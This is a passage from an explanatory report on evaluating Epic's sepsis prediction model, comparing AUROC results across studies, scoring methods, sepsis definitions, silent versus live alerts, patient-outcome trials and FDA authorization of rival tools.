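The results from the other four systems fit this explanation. Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first lactate order and found that the AUROC fell by 0.02 at most. Their live alerts may have prompted some of the lactate tests, though, which would make the fall look smaller. Dutta and colleagues do not explain the rise in the second measure, and it isn't clear why the culture and antibiotic cut-offs did not produce the same pattern. Their lactate result is therefore weak evidence that version 2 follows clinicians' suspicions, but it leaves the question open.

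### Easy patients and missing cases

At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and many had no sign of it. The AUROC measures how often a model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it, and about seven in ten of these comparisons were between a sepsis patient and someone well enough to go home. A model can get most of those right by giving higher scores to patients who are seriously ill.

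Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, not 0.89. The best-balanced threshold for this group flagged 36% of patients and caught 69% of the sepsis cases, about twice as many as flagging the same number at random would have caught. One in five flagged patients had sepsis, compared with one in ten of the whole group. The model therefore helps modestly with the patients for whom a hospital most needs it. When Dutta and colleagues scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

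The same effect probably explains some of the variation among the other four systems. Half the visits at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, lasted about five hours or less. Wong and colleagues offer the related explanation that the model is better at finding infections patients have on arrival than those that develop in the hospital.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because the early scores vary too much. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15% in Oregon, 20% at MetroHealth and 30% at Michigan.

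Counting those patients as missed would lower the model's sensitivity from 60% to 54% at Emory and to 42% at Michigan. That scoring is harsh, since staff are usually already examining a patient in the first hour and an alert has little time to help. But up to three in ten sepsis patients may get no usable score before onset, which matters to a hospital that expects the model to cover all of them.

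### Why the Michigan figures can't be compared directly

At Michigan, the AUROC before clinicians acted was 0.47 for version 1 in the 2024 study and 0.80 for version 2 in the 2026 study. Almost everything else also changed between the two studies, so Epic's revision may not explain the whole difference.

Kamran and colleagues studied only inpatients. The later study, at Michigan from November 2024 to March 2025, also included emergency visits. It used Sepsis-3 instead of the combined CDC and Medicare criteria, and it did not count orders for fluids as a sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis. The blood count rule removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the 2026 figures.

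Unequal lengths of stay probably lowered the AUROC in 2024, but they mattered less in the later Michigan data. The median patient without sepsis stayed about 17 hours, compared with 86 earlier, and the median patient with sepsis met the criteria after about 9 hours, compared with 5.

These differences can matter a lot. Version 1's formula never changed, but its AUROC before sepsis onset was 0.62 in the 2024 study and as high as 0.84 at one of the four systems in 2026.

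Patients admitted through Mass General Brigham's emergency departments allow a closer comparison of the two versions. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 for this group. They dated Sepsis-3 from the first culture or antibiotics, so this figure excludes scores from after treatment began. The nearest figure for version 1 is the 0.53 that Kamran and colleagues found for inpatients before the first blood culture order. The hospitals, years and definitions differ, but both figures exclude the easy emergency visits. By this comparison, version 2 is clearly better than chance but well short of 0.90.

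## How should a clinical warning model be evaluated?

Published AUROCs for version 2 run from 0.53 to 0.94. Much of that range comes from how researchers scored the model, since one study at Tufts Medicine got 0.86, 0.62 and 0.53 from the same patients. An evaluator has to decide when to stop counting a patient's scores, whether to score whole stays or single predictions, who counts as having sepsis, and whether staff can see the alerts during the test. Even good results under all of these choices would not show whether patients do better when the model is used.

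### When to stop counting

The first order for a culture, antibiotics or lactate is only a rough guide to when staff began to suspect sepsis. In the Berlin intensive care records that Do and colleagues used, half the patients without sepsis received antibiotics. Ending the evaluation at such a routine order can make a model look worse than it is.

The opposite error occurs when a doctor suspects sepsis before placing the order that is supposed to mark that suspicion. A worried doctor may repeat a blood count hours before sending a culture, and the studies of Epic's model don't treat a blood count as a sign of recognition. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* cites several reports in which having certain tests on record was associated with illness, whatever the results were. A model can therefore pick up a doctor's suspicion before the order.

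The formal onset time is no better a guide to when a warning would help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centers about example cases. The times when they would have treated the patients differed from the Sepsis-3 onset times.

Because the errors run in both directions, it makes sense to report results for several cut-offs, as Kamran and colleagues did, and to read a sample of charts to find out why staff placed the first order. Later summaries can leave out some of these results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65. From the 2024 Michigan study, it used the 0.62 for scores up to sepsis onset rather than the 0.47 for scores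 before the first order.

### Stays or single predictions

Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 in silent mode, without local training, on 31,951 visits to three Tufts hospitals between August and October 2024, and scored it in three ways. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the visits.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Per stay | A sepsis patient's highest score in the 8 hours before onset with another patient's highest score over the whole visit | 0.86 |
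| Per prediction | Patients at the same hour after arrival, by whether sepsis follows within 8 hours | 0.62 |
| Per prediction, with muting | The same, but each alert silences further alerts for 8 hours | 0.53 |

The per-prediction results are averages of hourly AUROCs, with more weight given to hours with more patients. Starting at the second hour, each hourly AUROC uses each patient's highest score from the previous two hours.

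A made-up example shows how one model can produce such different figures. Ten patients do not develop sepsis. Eight of them have minor complaints, score below 5 and go home within five hours. The other two are very ill, stay for days and score 20 and 30. An eleventh patient scores 25 and develops sepsis 20 hours after arrival. When whole stays are compared, the sepsis patient ranks above nine of the ten others, for an AUROC of 0.9. At hour 15, only the two very ill patients remain for comparison, and the sepsis patient ranks above one of them, for an AUROC of 0.5.

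Tufts had many patients like the eight. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, and the score never rose above 3 in half of all visits.

Muting lowers the AUROC further because an early alert hides later ones. If a patient's score passes the threshold at hour 3 and stays high until sepsis begins at hour 13, the first alert counts as false because it came ten hours ahead, outside the eight-hour limit. Muting then hides most of the alerts in the last eight hours, even though staff did get a warning. The 0.53 therefore depends as much on the muting rule and the eight-hour limit as on the model.

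Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring per stay systematically inflates the AUROC, partly because patients without sepsis have shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis) and so fewer chances of a false alarm. But most of the 6.8 days came after sepsis had begun, when scores no longer counted. A sepsis patient had at most eight hours, or about 32 scores, to reach a high score. A quarter of the other patients stayed for more than 30 hours and had over 120 scores. Those patients had more chances of a false alarm than sepsis patients had of a correct one, which tends to lower the AUROC.

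Do and colleagues' results also suggest that per-stay scoring doesn't systematically inflate AUROC. They scored one model on the same intensive care patients, both per stay and on every prediction. Per-stay scoring gave a lower AUROC on American records and about the same AUROC on records from Berlin. However, intensive care patients rarely go home after five hours, so per-stay scoring could still inflate a model's AUROC in an emergency department.

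The gap at Tufts is also unusually large. Wong and colleagues scored version 2 both ways at four health systems, and its AUROC was only 0.03 to 0.07 lower for single predictions of sepsis within four hours than for whole stays. At Tufts it was 0.24 lower. The lack of local training may account for some of the difference, but the hourly averaging probably matters more. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and the model also gave its highest scores early. Pooling the predictions from all hours raises the AUROC when scores and cases are both concentrated early, while comparing patients only within the same hour removes that effect. The averaging also gives a lot of weight to later hours, when few cases began.

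0.62 is a fair measure of how well the model does a hard task, picking out the next sepsis case among patients who have been in the hospital equally long, but it doesn't show that 0.86 is wrong.

Tuttle and colleagues have stronger evidence about false alarms. At a threshold of 25, version 2 produced 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions. The per-patient figure is the right one if an alert puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but the per-prediction figure is better if a nurse has to go to the bedside for each alert.

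The time limit for counting an alert as correct matters just as much. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one beginning any time later in the stay. In the Houston study, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 31% of the visits with a version 1 alert involved sepsis at some point. When the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, the positive predictive value was 7.6%.

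An overall figure can also hide how a model performs in the group with the most sepsis cases. At Tufts, people over 69 accounted for more than half of the cases. In that group, the per-stay AUROC was 0.75, and the model flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis.

### Who counts as having sepsis

Sepsis-3 counts only patients whom staff treated for infection, so a patient whose sepsis staff missed is counted as not having sepsis. If the model flagged that patient, the alert counts as a false alarm even though a hospital would want it, and if the model also missed the patient, the miss counts as a correct result. This error can make a model look better or worse than it is, and the AUROC does not show which.

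Studies whose definitions share a name also apply different rules. Wong and colleagues required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Tuttle and colleagues required orders for both, and measured organ dysfunction with qSOFA, a short bedside version of the SOFA score. Do and colleagues had no culture data for Berlin, so they counted three days of antibiotics as a suspected infection.

The main alternative is for physicians to read the charts. Bayesian Health, which sells a competing sepsis warning tool, used this method in a study for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), summarized in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026). Software first set aside patients with no sign of infection or of sepsis-related organ dysfunction. Physicians who did not know the software's output reviewed the remaining charts, decided who had sepsis and dated its onset. They also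 checked some of the charts the software had set aside. They judged that 233 of 7,732 visits involved sepsis.

Chart review can find a sepsis case that nobody treated, which a rule based on antibiotics can't. It still depends on what staff wrote down and which tests they ordered, so the chart of a patient who got little attention may not contain enough evidence to judge. Reviewing all 227,091 visits in the four-system study would take too long, but physicians could review a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients whom nobody treated for sepsis. They could then estimate how many cases the automatic definition misses and how many of those the model caught.

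### Whether staff can see the alerts

Live alerts can distort a model's measured accuracy. A false alarm can prompt clinicians to place the orders that define sepsis, and the alert is then counted as correct. This was a concern at the four health systems that tested version 2. An alert can also lead to treatment that stops an infection before any organ fails. The patient then never meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert is counted as false even though it helped.

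*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured the second effect in simulations. When a model's alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% and its positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model had not changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* similarly concludes that a falling AUROC after launch can be a sign of benefit and a steady one can hide harm. It suggests that the early Michigan findings might be interpreted differently for this reason. However, treatment prompted by alerts is unlikely to explain the AUROC of 0.63 in the 2021 validation, which excluded the stays eligible for alerts.

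Ansari and colleagues propose a correction for the positive predictive value:

corrected value = observed value − (change in the outcome rate due to the model ÷ share of patients flagged)

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 20 of them develop the condition, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents it in another 10. The observed positive predictive value is 20%. The alerts lowered the outcome rate among all patients by 1 percentage point. Dividing that by the 10% of patients flagged gives a correction of 10 percentage points, so the corrected value is 30%. The number of cases prevented is hard to estimate because this requires a reliable measure of how well the treatment works, free of hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. The method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's produces a new score every 15 minutes.

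Silent mode avoids both distortions. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends it for checking a model's accuracy and estimating the number of alerts before launch. Silent mode is harder to arrange once a model is in use. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care and could not turn them all off. A hospital could instead hide the scores of randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes ethically difficult once clinicians consider the tool part of standard care.

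### Do patients benefit?

To find out whether an alert helps patients, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors see the alerts with similar patients whose doctors don't, which silent mode alone can't do. The MetroHealth trial made this comparison for version 1 in one emergency department between August and December 2019. According to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, the analysis included 598 patients. The software sent alerts to staff for 285 of them and recorded alerts silently for the other 313.

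Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over the next four weeks, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial and later worked on the four-system study, told Contagion that validation studies address the question "How does the model do?" when the useful question is whether a physician does better with it.

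Pharmacists also received the alerts, so the gain can't be credited to the model alone. The analysis covered only patients with sepsis, so it can't be used to measure the harm false alarms did to everyone else.

A trial in Thailand suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to how much time an alert saves. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the trial's model had an AUROC of 0.93. Its alerts raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but shortened the median wait by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. The Cleveland alerts saved about 40 minutes, even though their model has done far worse in most tests. Cleveland's patients had been waiting three hours, so there was more time to save.

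The evidence on deaths is less reliable, including the 44% lower odds of death that Epic cited to Becker's. Mortality was not one of the MetroHealth trial's two main outcomes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of many kinds of alert and found a 19% lower risk of death when hospitals used alerts.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from May 2026, reports a larger effect for Epic's model. It compares 86,884 hospital encounters before one health system began showing clinicians the scores with 14,254 afterward. The researchers used models trained on the earlier period to estimate that 1.82% of the later patients would have died without the alerts. The actual figure was 1.21%. Long stays and antibiotic use were also lower than expected.

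That is a third fewer deaths among all inpatients, most of whom never had sepsis. At the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study, 46% of the patients who died in the hospital had sepsis. If the share was similar here, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly three-quarters of deaths among patients with sepsis to produce that drop, which is hard to believe.

Differences between the two periods are a more likely explanation for much of the drop. The earlier period lasted almost 15 months and included a full winter, while the later one ran from late August to late December and missed January and February, when flu is often at its worst. Sepsis was also less common in the later period, which suggests the patients were already healthier. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so anything else that changed at the hospitals in August 2024 would also look like an effect of the model.

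The preprint's abstract does not specify the version. The launch came two years after Epic released version 2, so version 2 is more likely, but more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 a year later. No randomized trial of version 2 appears to have been published. Wong and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that its effect on mortality still needed study. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* reports that few randomized trials have shown that sepsis models in general improve patient outcomes.

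### What the FDA has accepted

The FDA has authorized at least two sepsis prediction tools, for different uses. Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, is for adults whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. It makes a single prediction about the next 24 hours from up to 22 measurements. Evaluators don't need to test whether doctors suspected sepsis before the tool predicted it, because its use requires that suspicion.

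Bayesian Health's tool, which the FDA cleared on April 30, 2026, monitors all adults in emergency departments and hospital wards, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The company obtained clearance by showing that its tool was "substantially equivalent" to Sepsis ImmunoScore. The tool's 115 inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations, so it could pick up clinicians' suspicions in the same way as Epic's model.

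CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports company officials' claim that their device is the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The validation study in the FDA summary did not test that claim. It counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after sepsis onset, and it did not separate flags that came before the first culture or antibiotic order from those that came after.

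Even on those terms, the tool missed one of the company's targets, which was to show that it flags more than 80% of patients with sepsis. It flagged 79.4%, and the margin of error extended down to 74.2%. The FDA accepted the tool on the "totality" of its performance, which included results for individual flags. Of 1,895 flags, 221 were correct, or about one in nine. The summary reports results for both patients and flags, and uses physicians' chart reviews to decide who had sepsis, which the large studies of Epic's model did not do.

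It is unclear whether Epic's model needs FDA authorization. The FDA's category for these tools covers software that uses "advanced algorithms" to help clinicians predict or diagnose sepsis, which seems to describe Epic's model, but US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. There seems to be no public FDA decision on either version. The May 2026 preprint calls the model safe and effective under "Software as a Medical Device principles", but this is not a regulator's finding.

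Bayesian Health has a plan to monitor its tool's accuracy after launch and investigate any decline, a condition of showing that the tool performs as described. For Epic's model, hospitals are largely responsible for this work. Wong and colleagues and Patel and colleagues both urge hospitals to test the model on their own patients before relying on it.
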